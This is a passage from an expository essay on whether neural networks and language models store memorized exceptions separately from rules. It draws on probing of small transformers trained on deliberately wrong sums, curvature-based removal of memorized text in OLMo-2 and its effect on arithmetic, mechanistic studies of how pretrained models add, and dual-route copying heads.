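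For sums with memorized wrong answers, the correct first digit was the top prediction at layer 2 about 50% of the time, and the memorized one about 10%. At layer 3, the last of the layers numbered 0 to 3, the correct digit was on top close to 0% of the time and the memorized one close to 100%. The model therefore computes at least part of the correct sum, then replaces it with the memorized answer in the last layer. Du and colleagues found the same sequence in a larger transformer with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained from scratch on the same task.

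Override predicts this pattern. Under switching, the correct answer should not be detectable at all on memorized items. But a system that added the leading digits and ignored the carry would also score about 50%, so layer 2 may contain an unfinished sum. An average of 50% is also consistent with the model bypassing the rule on only some memorized sums.

The second task allows a stronger test because its rule has an identifiable intermediate step. Du and colleagues invented people and relationships and trained an eight-layer transformer on statements about them and questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by rule, the model has to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. They gave 5% of the 6,400 training questions a randomly chosen person as the answer. For those questions, a probe at layer 5 identified the correct person more than 30% of the time,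 compared with 5% by chance. The memorized answer became readable from layer 4, and the answers to new questions from layer 2.

A model that has only memorized the answer to the question about Adam could give it without identifying the mentor, Drew. To test whether the memorized answer depended on this step, Du and colleagues trained a probe to identify the mentor from the residual stream at a given layer, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. Then they let the model continue from the altered vector. The memorized answer became much less probable, especially after a deletion at layer 2. The deletions reduced correct answers on new questions even more. As controls, they deleted a random direction and the average direction for all the mentors.

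The switching hypothesis has trouble explaining this result, because it implies that the mentor plays no part in retrieving a memorized answer. The simplest form of override doesn't fully explain it either. If the rule and the memory ran independently until the last layer, removing the mentor would spoil only the rule's answer. Instead, the memory seems to use the rule's intermediate result as one of its cues.

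The model's circuits are consistent with this. Du and colleagues estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to an answer and kept the smallest set of connections that reproduced 99% of the effect. They found one such circuit for new questions and another for memorized wrong answers. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new questions lay largely inside the one for memorized answers.

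### Damage to the rule and damage to the memory

It may be possible to remove the memory alone, even if it depends on the rule's intermediate steps. Du and colleagues gave the same sum to the finished addition model and to a copy saved before it had memorized the wrong answers. They then replaced the activations of an MLP layer in the finished model with those from the earlier copy. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the finished model's support for the memorized answer, while accuracy on new sums was 100%.

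The dependence is one-sided, because removing the mentor harms both abilities while the change to the MLP layers harms only the memory. In the second experiment, however, the inserted activations came from a model that was computing the correct sum, so inserting them may have added support for the correct answer as well as deleting the memory. Doshi's pruning is the better evidence on that point, because it adds nothing to the network.

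Memorizing a wrong answer can require only small changes to individual neurons. Before memorization, one neuron in the addition model was active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Researchers have found similar rough numerical heuristics in pretrained models. The neuron's activation was 2.07 for 3536 + 4028, whose correct total, 7564, falls in the second range. The training data gave the answer as 6108. After the model memorized that answer, the neuron's activation for this sum fell to 0.18, while its behavior on other sums stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call such adjustments outlier heuristics. They resemble the changes in Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature network, which stored its exception by changing the weights that also handled the rule.

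Du and colleagues also tested whether the model looks up a memorized answer from a fixed key. They disabled important attention heads by forcing each position to attend only to itself. In the addition model, disabling the heads that read the thousands digits harmed new sums much more than memorized ones. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits affected memorized answers more. They infer that the memory draws on many parts of the input, so losing one part weakens it without erasing it.

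Those two lesions also form a double dissociation, but that doesn't imply two routes. The first digit of a correct total depends mostly on the thousands digits, while a memorized answer can depend on any digit. The two tasks use the same parts to different degrees, as in Plaut's reading network.

Together, the experiments make switching unlikely for these small models. They support an amended version of override, in which the stored answer is partly built from the computation that applies the rule. A graded system remains possible for Doshi's one-layer network, where the two answers compete. It fits Du's transformers less well, because there the correct answer leads at one layer and has almost vanished at the next.

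### Which comes first, the rule or the exceptions?

Du's addition model learned the rule first. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct answer to almost all the sums that had wrong answers in its training data. It began to replace those answers with the wrong ones only after step 5,000. Liu and Lu found nearly the opposite. At the very start of training, their networks' accuracy rose slightly faster on wrong answers than on correct ones, and the networks reached high accuracy on new sums only much later.

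Du and colleagues compared the rule's answer with the memorized answer on the same sums, whereas Liu and Lu compared correct and wrong training sums before their networks could handle new sums. Liu and Lu's networks were therefore probably memorizing both kinds. Their result shows that networks memorize wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at first, but it doesn't show a network learning exceptions to a rule it has already learned.

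The task also matters. In ordinary addition, the leading digits of the two numbers narrow the first digit of the total to two possibilities, so a model benefits from learning even part of the rule. Learning part of the rule doesn't help in modular addition, because knowing only that the first number is 3 leaves every answer from 0 to 112 equally likely.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this property to explain why the network initially learns the wrong answers faster. Correct sums that begin with 3 all have different answers, but when the answers are random, some repeat by chance. The network can therefore make quick progress on the random answers by linking 3 directly to a repeated one, before it has learned anything about the second number.

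Liu and Lu emphasize the method of training. They updated the weights using all the training sums at once, whereas Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048. When every update includes every wrong answer, the small group of wrong answers can receive a larger push per example:

progress per example = (group's gradient · total gradient) / number of examples in the group

The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights alters the error fastest, and the dot product measures how well two directions agree. If there are 95 correct sums and five wrong ones, and the dot product is 9 for the correct group and 1 for the wrong group, dividing by group size gives progress of about 0.09 for each correct sum and 0.2 for each wrong one. In small batches, the wrong answers change from one update to the next, so a weight change that helps with one batch may do nothing for the next.

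Liu and Lu looked for the same effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits. With 5% of the labels wrong, its accuracy after the first pass through the data was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the correct ones. By the second pass, it was 6.47% on the wrong labels and 46.29% on the correct ones. These results are weak evidence for the effect, because guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

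The order also depends on whether you look at outputs or weights. Swaroop applied his wave reconstruction to networks that had just memorized their training data and still had near-zero accuracy on new sums. The rebuilt networks already had substantial accuracy. A network can therefore contain much of a rule well before its answers show it, so an error like "goed" is a late sign of what a learner has acquired.

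### The Rules-and-Facts model

In these experiments, the strength of weight decay often determines whether a network keeps the wrong answers it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on modular addition with 10% wrong answers, using four levels of weight decay. With none, the network memorized everything and failed on new sums. With a little, it learned the rule and kept the wrong answers. With five times as much, it learned the rule and dropped them, and with ten times as much, training failed. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues is simple enough to explain mathematically why there is a trade-off between learning the rule and keeping the wrong answers, and what lets a learner avoid it.

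In symbols, an input x of d random numbers gets its label from the rule with probability 1 − ε. The rule is called the teacher, and w* is its list of weights:

label = sign(w* · x / √d)

With probability ε, a coin flip sets the training label instead of the teacher. The memorization error is the share of these random labels that the learner gets wrong, and the generalization error is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new input. Random guessing gives 0.5 for both errors. A learner that matches the teacher perfectly also has a memorization error of 0.5, because a coin flip agrees with the teacher half the time.

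In the main example, ε = 0.1 and there are about 2.2 training examples for each of the d numbers. A linear model has one weight per number and outputs the sign of a weighted sum, just as the teacher does. To fit a random label, training has to move these weights away from the teacher's. Because the same weights determine the output for every new input, memorizing each fact makes the model less accurate on the rule. Changing the regularization strength λ trades errors on the facts against errors on the rule, but no value of λ makes both low.

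A kernel learner has more room. It compares an input with every training example and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight:

output for x = sum over training examples of (weight × K(ρ))

Here ρ measures the overlap between x and the training example. It is about 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. K turns this overlap into similarity. The calculation resembles the exemplar model that Hofmann and colleagues fitted to GPT-J, except that training sets the weights. It is also equivalent to an extremely wide network whose first layer stays random, and K depends on that network's activation function.

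Only two properties of K affect the errors in this setting:

μ1² = K'(0)

μ*² = K(1) − K(0) − K'(0)

The first is the slope of K at zero, which determines how strongly the learner responds to slight overlaps between an input and the labelled examples. Thousands of these overlaps together reveal the teacher, which is how the learner picks up the rule. The second is the extra similarity an input has with itself, beyond what a straight line with that slope would give. It lets the learner store a label for one input while hardly affecting its output on any other.

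A simple kernel with these properties is K(ρ) = μ1²ρ + μ*²ρ². If d is 10,000, two unrelated inputs have an overlap of about 0.01, so the first term is 1% of its full size and the second is 0.01%. When an input repeats a training example, both terms are at full size.

For the square loss, which penalizes the squared difference between output and label, Farné and colleagues derive the λ that gives the lowest generalization error. At ε = 0.1, their formula amounts to

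λ + μ*² = 0.94 μ1²

as long as μ*² is no larger than the right-hand side. The best rule learner needs a certain amount of slack so that the random labels don't distort the rule. Regularization provides slack by letting the learner miss some labels. The μ*² term provides it by storing them. The table shows how much of each is needed for kernels based on three common functions and for the ideal balance.

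| Kernel | μ1² | μ*² | μ*²/μ1² | Best λ/μ1² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Erf (an S-shaped function) | 0.424 | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ReLU | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Ideal balance | any | 0.94 μ1² | 0.94 | 0 |

With the best λ, all four models reach the same generalization error, 0.2084. The lowest error any method could achieve from this much data is 0.2008, so most of the remaining error comes from having few examples. The linear model has to get many of the facts wrong to reach 0.2084, while the kernel with the ideal balance needs no regularization and reproduces every random label at the same generalization error. The ReLU kernel comes fairly close, since with less regularization it can fit nearly all the facts and keep its generalization error low, but the erf kernel can't do both.

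Spare capacity is therefore necessary, but it has to be of the right kind. Liu and Lu saw a related benefit of size in modular addition. Once their ReLU networks were large enough to memorize all the wrong answers, making them even larger tended to improve accuracy on new sums.

This model has features of both one system and two. The learner is a single sum of graded similarities, as in the single-system account. With the simple kernel above, that sum also splits exactly into a part with ρ and a part with ρ². Deleting the ρ² part would erase the stored facts and leave the answers to new inputs almost unchanged, so that part is a separate route for memory by the definition used for language models. Both parts contribute to the output for a memorized input, so the learner does not switch between them.

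The theory covers only learners with a fixed way of comparing inputs. To see what happens when a network learns its own features, Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers on cats and dogs with correct labels and on cars with random ones. They then froze the features and retrained only the final layer at different strengths of regularization. With the features of a four-layer network, the regularization strength that worked best for classifying new cats and dogs still gave every car the random label it was trained with. With a two-layer network, there was still some conflict between classifying new animals well and remembering the cars' labels. This problem is easier than learning "went", however, because cars look different from cats and dogs, whereas nothing about the sound of "go" marks it as irregular.

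### How far random labels resemble facts and irregular verbs

A model has to memorize a random label, just as it has to memorize the capital of France. But no rule produces a competing answer for the capital that the model must suppress, so we can infer little about how it recalls Paris from evidence that networks override the rule on wrong sums. Facts also appear in many wordings and alongside related facts, while each wrong sum appears in only one form.

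Wrong sums are a better model of "went" than of Paris, because irregular verbs also compete with a regular form. But Du's model trained on each wrong sum as often as on each correct one, roughly 600 times, whereas English speakers hear "went" far more often than most regular past tenses. A model might develop a more independent route for frequent exceptions than was found in these experiments, because it would have more opportunities to learn a direct connection from "go" to "went".

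The proportion of exceptions in these experiments can also be unlike that in any language. The Tolerance Principle, a proposal about how children learn grammar, says that a learner adopts a rule for N items only if there are no more than N/ln N exceptions. For the roughly 6,400 training sums in Liu and Lu's experiments, that limit is about 730, or 11%. Their networks had the rule in their weights even with 80% exceptions, although they could hardly use it. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) moves closer to language by training BabyBERTa, a small language model, on a mix of sentences that follow a rule and sentences that break it. With 4,000 training sentences or fewer, the model had learned nothing of the rule after four passes through the data, even when there were no exceptions.

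The largest difference between these wrong answers and irregular verbs is that most irregular verbs are partly regular, as "kept" is. Du and colleagues made sure that their wrong answers had no digit in common with the correct ones, so the rule's output could not supply any part of the memorized answer. With "kept", the rule could supply everything except the vowel, and experiments with random labels cannot test whether a network uses the rule in this way.

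## Removing memorized text from OLMo-2, and what happened to arithmetic

In a pretrained language model, the closest substitute for deliberately wrong sums is text that the model can recite. The training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models, is public, so researchers can give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it recites the rest word for word. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this test on the version with seven billion weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They stopped most of the recitation by deleting parts of the model's weight matrices. The model still solved logic puzzles about as well as before, but it recalled fewer facts, and its arithmetic declined even more. The decline in arithmetic is hard to explain if facts and rules use separate routes, because addition follows a clear rule.

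### Why memories look flat on average

Merullo and colleagues decided what to delete by estimating curvature. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Once training has finished, small changes to the weights mostly increase the loss, but some matter much more than others. Take a direction in the space of weights, meaning a combination of changes to many weights at once, and move the weights a small distance δ along it:

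increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × δ²

If δ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.02 along a direction with a curvature of 4, but by only 0.0002 along one with a curvature of 0.04. Researchers call the first direction sharp and the second flat.

Merullo and colleagues removed memorized text by deleting the flat directions, because they averaged the curvature over a large body of text. Earlier studies measured curvature for one training example at a time and found that memorized examples are unusually sharp, which seems to imply deleting the sharp directions instead. The sharpness makes sense, because a model that can recite a passage only when its weights are set just right will fail after a small change.

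Suppose a model was trained on 10,000 passages, and one direction in its weights helps it recite only one of them. That direction has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others, so its average curvature is 0.01. Another direction helps a little with every passage and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. The first direction's average is 100 times lower, even though its curvature is 100 times higher for the one passage it helps the model recite. Deleting it would ruin the model's recitation of that passage without affecting the other 9,999.

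A low average therefore means that few passages depend on a direction, but the model could use that direction either to recall something or to work something out.

### How the edit works

Measuring every curvature directly is impossible in a large model. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so a table with an entry for every pair would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables for each matrix.

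They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W in the MLP layers, they recorded the vector of activations a that entered it and the gradient g on its output side, which shows how the loss would change if each output changed. To calculate the gradients, they sampled the next token from the model's own predictions instead of taking it from the text. They then averaged over tokens:

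A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

F ≈ G ⊗ A

Each entry of A is the average product of two activations, and each entry of G is the average product of two gradients. In G ⊗ A, every entry of G multiplies the whole of A. This product approximates the Fisher information F, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights and is used as a proxy for the curvature of the loss.

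The next step breaks W into simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. The input directions v_j are the eigenvectors of A, and the eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared size of the activations along v_j. The output directions u_i are the eigenvectors of G, and λ_i shows how strongly the loss responds to changes along u_i. Then

W = sum over i and j of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

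and the estimated curvature of each piece is λ_i μ_j. The product is small if the inputs hardly ever point along v_j or if the loss hardly responds to u_i.

Merullo and colleagues ranked the pieces by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. This can delete most of the pieces. For example, if the λ values are 10 and 2 and the μ values are 6 and 1, the four products are 60, 12, 10 and 2. The largest is 71% of the total, so the edit would keep that piece and delete the other three.

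The researchers made this cut in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, and did not change the attention heads. The ranking itself uses no information about which passages the model has memorized, but the researchers did use memorized passages to choose the layers.

Before deleting anything, they checked whether memorized text activates the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text does. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did. Both kinds of text activated both kinds of direction, so the difference is one of degree.

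### What the model lost

The main test used passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. A second test used well-known historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the layers. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. For comparison, they tried BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns from examples of memorized and ordinary text which individual weights to switch off.

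| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation, quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Evaluating "true" and "false" expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
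| School word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The curvature edit changes how the model recites memorized text. Given "Double, double toil and trouble", the original model continues with Shakespeare's next line, while the edited model repeats "toil and trouble". Both models complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

Merullo and colleagues summarize the other tests by the share of its original score that the model kept. It kept 95–106% on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that come with a source text, 74–86% on facts from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. These ranges cover only a selection of tests. The model did worse on some others, keeping 40% of its score on multistep arithmetic and 63% on an object-counting task.

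The model lost 13 points on the trivia test that required it to answer from memory, but only four on the one that also supplied the relevant Wikipedia page. It can still process the questions and produce answers, so the damage is mainly to the stored facts or to the model's access to them.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original score for the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. The frequency ranking is rough, because the researchers inferred it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from averaging, since more passages depend on a common fact than on a rare one. People similarly retain irregular verbs better when the verbs are common.

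On one word problem, the edited model makes only one arithmetic error, in the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both work out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and both write 20 + 80 + 160. The original then gives the correct total, 260, but the edited model gives 220. The researchers picked this example because the two responses match so closely, and many other responses differed more.

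The paper's example of improved logic is less convincing. The edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as false, whereas the original evaluates it as true. But the edited model also wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It reaches the correct answer only because it then parses the full expression incorrectly. The higher score on such expressions may be real, but this example isn't evidence of better reasoning.

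Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with weights that it uses for little else. Choosing between them requires knowing how a language model adds, and the most detailed evidence on this comes from other models.

### How pretrained models add

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examined four open models, Llama3-8B in the most detail. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late MLP layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Of these neurons, 91% responded to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it adds support for every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, such as the first number being even. The model answers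 158 because many of these neurons each add a little support for it.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on problems that didn't fit. More of these neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The mistakes therefore look more like cases where the correct answer had slightly less support than a wrong one than cases where a separately stored answer was missing.

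*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers and followed how its features affected each other. They found two parallel paths, one of which produces a rough sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that works like a lookup-table entry turns "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying a 1. When asked how it got 95, the model output a description of the school method, including the carried 1.

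The lookup feature is also active when the problem isn't written as a sum. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. However, their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

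Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on several circles. On a circle of period T, the number n has the angle

angle = 360° × n / T

so two numbers with the same remainder after division by T are in the same place. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, this works as follows, leaving out full turns:

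| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

In principle, the circle of period 100 is enough to identify any answer below 100. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, while they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The circles with shorter periods therefore make a rough answer exact, much as the last-digit path does in Claude.

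To check that the models use these circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation vector for a number with one rebuilt from only its line and circles. This restored the correct answer almost as well as the complete vector did, whereas a version fitted to the numbers in random order did not. They couldn't find the step that combines the angles, though. They suspect that the model uses the identity

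cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which requires it to multiply quantities from the two numbers. Nor does this method guarantee good arithmetic. On sums of numbers from 0 to 99, Llama was right 98.0% of the time but GPT-J only 80.5%.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer, that write the sum onto these circles. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The neurons form groups, each serving one period. On calendar questions, many of them multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other. This multiplication may be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find.

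The same neurons help answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of such a calculation into an ordinary addition problem, and in more than 60% of cases the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of these researchers work, suggests that models reuse the mechanism because they have a limited number of weights for everything they learn.

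These accounts overlap, because many of the patterns in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* are remainders, such as whether a number is even, and a remainder can be represented as a position on a circle. Researchers still disagree about whether the circles are the main method or one of many. Either way, each neuron contributes to many sums, so these models are unlikely to recall every two-digit sum as a separate fact. This makes the first explanation for OLMo-2's losses less plausible.

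### Why a rule could fall with the facts

The other explanation is that OLMo-2 has a rule for addition but keeps it in weights that it doesn't need for most text. Even in a text full of sums, most tokens are not the answer to one. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 10 at the one token in 1,000 that completes a calculation, and zero at the others. Its average curvature is 0.01, the same as for the direction in the earlier example that served only one memorized passage. The edit therefore treats the two directions alike, although the one used for arithmetic may work for any pair of numbers.

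Some of the evidence from OLMo-2 supports this. Compared with ordinary text, simple sums activated the flat directions in the edited layers more than the sharp ones. Questions that came with the relevant fact showed the opposite pattern when compared with memorized text. Performance generally fell more on tasks that relied more on the flat directions. Like a probe, though, this measurement shows where a task is active, not what the weights compute, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks depend on these directions.

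The lookup feature in Claude suggests another reason why arithmetic declined along with factual recall. A model can memorize that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as a schoolchild does. A rule that relies on a small table of such facts will fail if the table is damaged, even if the rest of the procedure is intact. Arithmetic would then test memory as well as rules, which makes its decline less surprising.

A less interesting possibility is that exact calculation is fragile. A slightly damaged model can often produce another acceptable word, but a sum has only one right answer. The rise in perplexity shows that the edit did some general harm, and arithmetic may be the first ability to degrade. The best control would be to delete equally important weights at random and repeat the tests, but Merullo and colleagues don't report one for these tasks.

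BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 90% of its score on school word problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. So general damage, at least as measured by perplexity, doesn't explain the whole loss in arithmetic after the curvature edit. The comparison is imperfect because BalancedSubnet does a different kind of damage. Given the start of a memorized passage, the model often writes "measure measure measure", and such repetition could raise perplexity without affecting arithmetic.

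The position of the edited layers also matters. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 build the sum and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an output token. Feucht's neurons are in layer 18 of Llama's 32. If OLMo-2 is organized similarly, the edited layers, 23 to 25, come after most of the addition, and the edit may have damaged the model's ability to state a sum it had already computed. Feucht and colleagues found a similar problem in unedited Llama. When it answered questions about months incorrectly, it had often computed the correct sum but failed to convert it into the right month. The edited OLMo-2 might likewise have represented 260 sheep internally before it wrote 220.

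### Testing the curvature method in smaller networks

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the edit and its task tests on another large language model. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It applies the idea to small networks and calculates each layer's Fisher information exactly instead of using K-FAC. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. In the first layer, keeping only the sharpest 45 or so directions gave almost the best possible accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so keeping only the sharpest ones did not separate the two.

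The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues estimated the whole network's curvature from correctly labelled photographs, the sharp directions mostly served the real task. When they included the wrong labels, the separation broke down across the whole network, although some individual layers still showed it. This supports the idea that a direction is flat only relative to a particular body of text. If so, measuring OLMo-2's curvature on text that is mostly sums should move the weights for arithmetic up the ranking and protect them from the edit.

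Bernstein and colleagues also built a linear model that shows how such an edit can delete useful knowledge. Each training example has some informative features and a "barcode", a list of random numbers that identifies the example but says nothing about the correct answer. With n examples, r informative features and d barcode numbers, the trained model uses chance patterns in the barcodes to fit errors in the labels. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards reduces its error on new examples by

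noise in the labels × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, the reduction is about 11% of the variance of the label noise. That calculation assumes that one can tell the barcodes from the informative features. The edit has only the size of each direction to go on, and an informative feature gets lost among the barcodes if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

The barcode numbers have a variance of 1, and the threshold in this example is 1.32, so a real feature with a variance of 1.2 would tend to disappear along with the noise. Arithmetic in OLMo-2 could be such a feature, useful but too weak in ordinary text to stand out. The linear model shows that useful features can be lost this way, but it doesn't establish that this is why OLMo-2 lost arithmetic ability.

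### A separation in one direction

The clearest separation in OLMo-2 is between recitation and logic. The same deletion removes almost all exact recitation of training text and leaves most logical reasoning scores nearly unchanged. The deleted pieces therefore meet the definition of a separate route for recitation, at least relative to those logic tasks. But deleting them harms arithmetic at least as much as factual recall, so they don't contain a separate route for facts relative to rules.

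Recitation and factual recall are also partly separable. After BalancedSubnet, the model could recite only 6.0% of the training passages but kept 98% of its score on trivia questions answered from memory. This fits the distinction between verbatim and factual memorization, but the method may have suppressed recitation without erasing the text, and most of the quotations survived.

The evidence does not include a lesion with the opposite effect, one that removes rules but leaves facts intact. Like JLU's scores without FCL's, the results could mean only that the abilities that suffered are easier to damage. Deleting the sharpest directions instead would probably not help, because nearly everything the model does depends on them. The 28 neurons in Llama are a better candidate, since removing them disables a rule that works for many kinds of question. But Feucht and colleagues tested the model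 on addition and the calendar, and did not test whether it could still name capitals or recite a quotation.

Merullo and colleagues' clearest result on exceptions comes from an image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, then applied the same kind of edit. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label to 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is equivalent to a lesion that makes someone say "goed" instead of "went" but still say "walked" correctly.

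The same edit might not have that effect on "went" in a language model. Each wrong label belonged to a single image, whereas "went" appears in a vast number of texts. A direction that stored "went" could therefore have high average curvature, and the word could survive the deletion, as the largest cities of countries did, even if the model stored it entirely separately from the rule for "-ed".

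## Two routes for copying text

The edit to OLMo-2 damaged one ability and spared another, but it didn't show that the reverse is possible. For copying text already in the prompt, there is evidence in both directions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified two groups of attention heads. Disabling one group left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate. Disabling the other had the opposite effect. The idea of two routes came from theories of how people read aloud.

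### Reading by two routes

According to dual-route theories of reading, people can turn print into speech in two ways. The lexical route recognizes a whole word and retrieves its pronunciation, while the sublexical route converts letters into sounds by rule. *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* gives the examples of "yacht" and the made-up word "sploice". Readers have to retrieve the pronunciation of "yacht" because the rules give the wrong one, and they have to sound out "sploice" because they have no pronunciation stored for it. The contrast is the same as that between "went" and "ricked" in the past-tense debate. *Contribution of the Cognitive Approach to Language Assessment to the Differential Diagnosis* explains that damage to the lexical route alone causes surface dyslexia, which makes words like "yacht" hard to read, while damage to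 the sublexical route alone causes phonological dyslexia, which affects words like "sploice".

Feucht's team drew their comparison from a third disorder, deep dyslexia. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia* (Marshall and Newcombe, 1966) describes a patient, G.R., who accidentally shot himself through the left side of the brain in 1944. About 20 years later, he read "canary" as "parrot" and "antique" as "vase". For "college" he said "school . . . not ordinary". He read 45% of nouns correctly, and 69% of his errors on nouns were words with a related meaning. He could evidently get from a printed word to roughly the right meaning, but often not to the word's sound. Researchers usually attribute deep dyslexia to damage in both routes, since an intact lexical route should produce "canary".

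### Copying one token at a time

Language models split "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word has appeared once in a text and the model reaches "w" again, an induction head, which is a type of attention head, predicts "ax" because "ax" followed "w" last time.

This takes two layers. In the first, a head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector for "ax" records that "w" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "w" forms a query that matches this record and copies "ax" to the current position. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer would not be enough, because "ax" and the second "w" initially have no information in common. Ordinary attention heads learn to perform these steps during training.

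The procedure works for any token, whatever its meaning, so it is a little like the variable that Pinker and Prince found missing from the 1986 network. Models also depend heavily on the procedure when meaning is no help. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The models' predictions on artificial token sequences fell to chance, whereas disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

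Copying token by token can't explain translation, though. A model may split the French for "potatoes" into four tokens and the English into two, so the tokens don't match one to one. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy whole words.

### Finding the heads with "waxwing"

To find such heads, they used activation patching, which means taking an activation from one run of a model and inserting it into another. The procedure for "waxwing" is as follows:

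1. Write a prompt with some random tokens, "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again and a final "w". The model can predict "ax" by copying.
2. Write a second prompt that has different random tokens before the line break and no "waxwing", so there is nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the second prompt.
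4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

The head's concept-copying score is

score = average of (probability of "ax" with the patch − probability without it)

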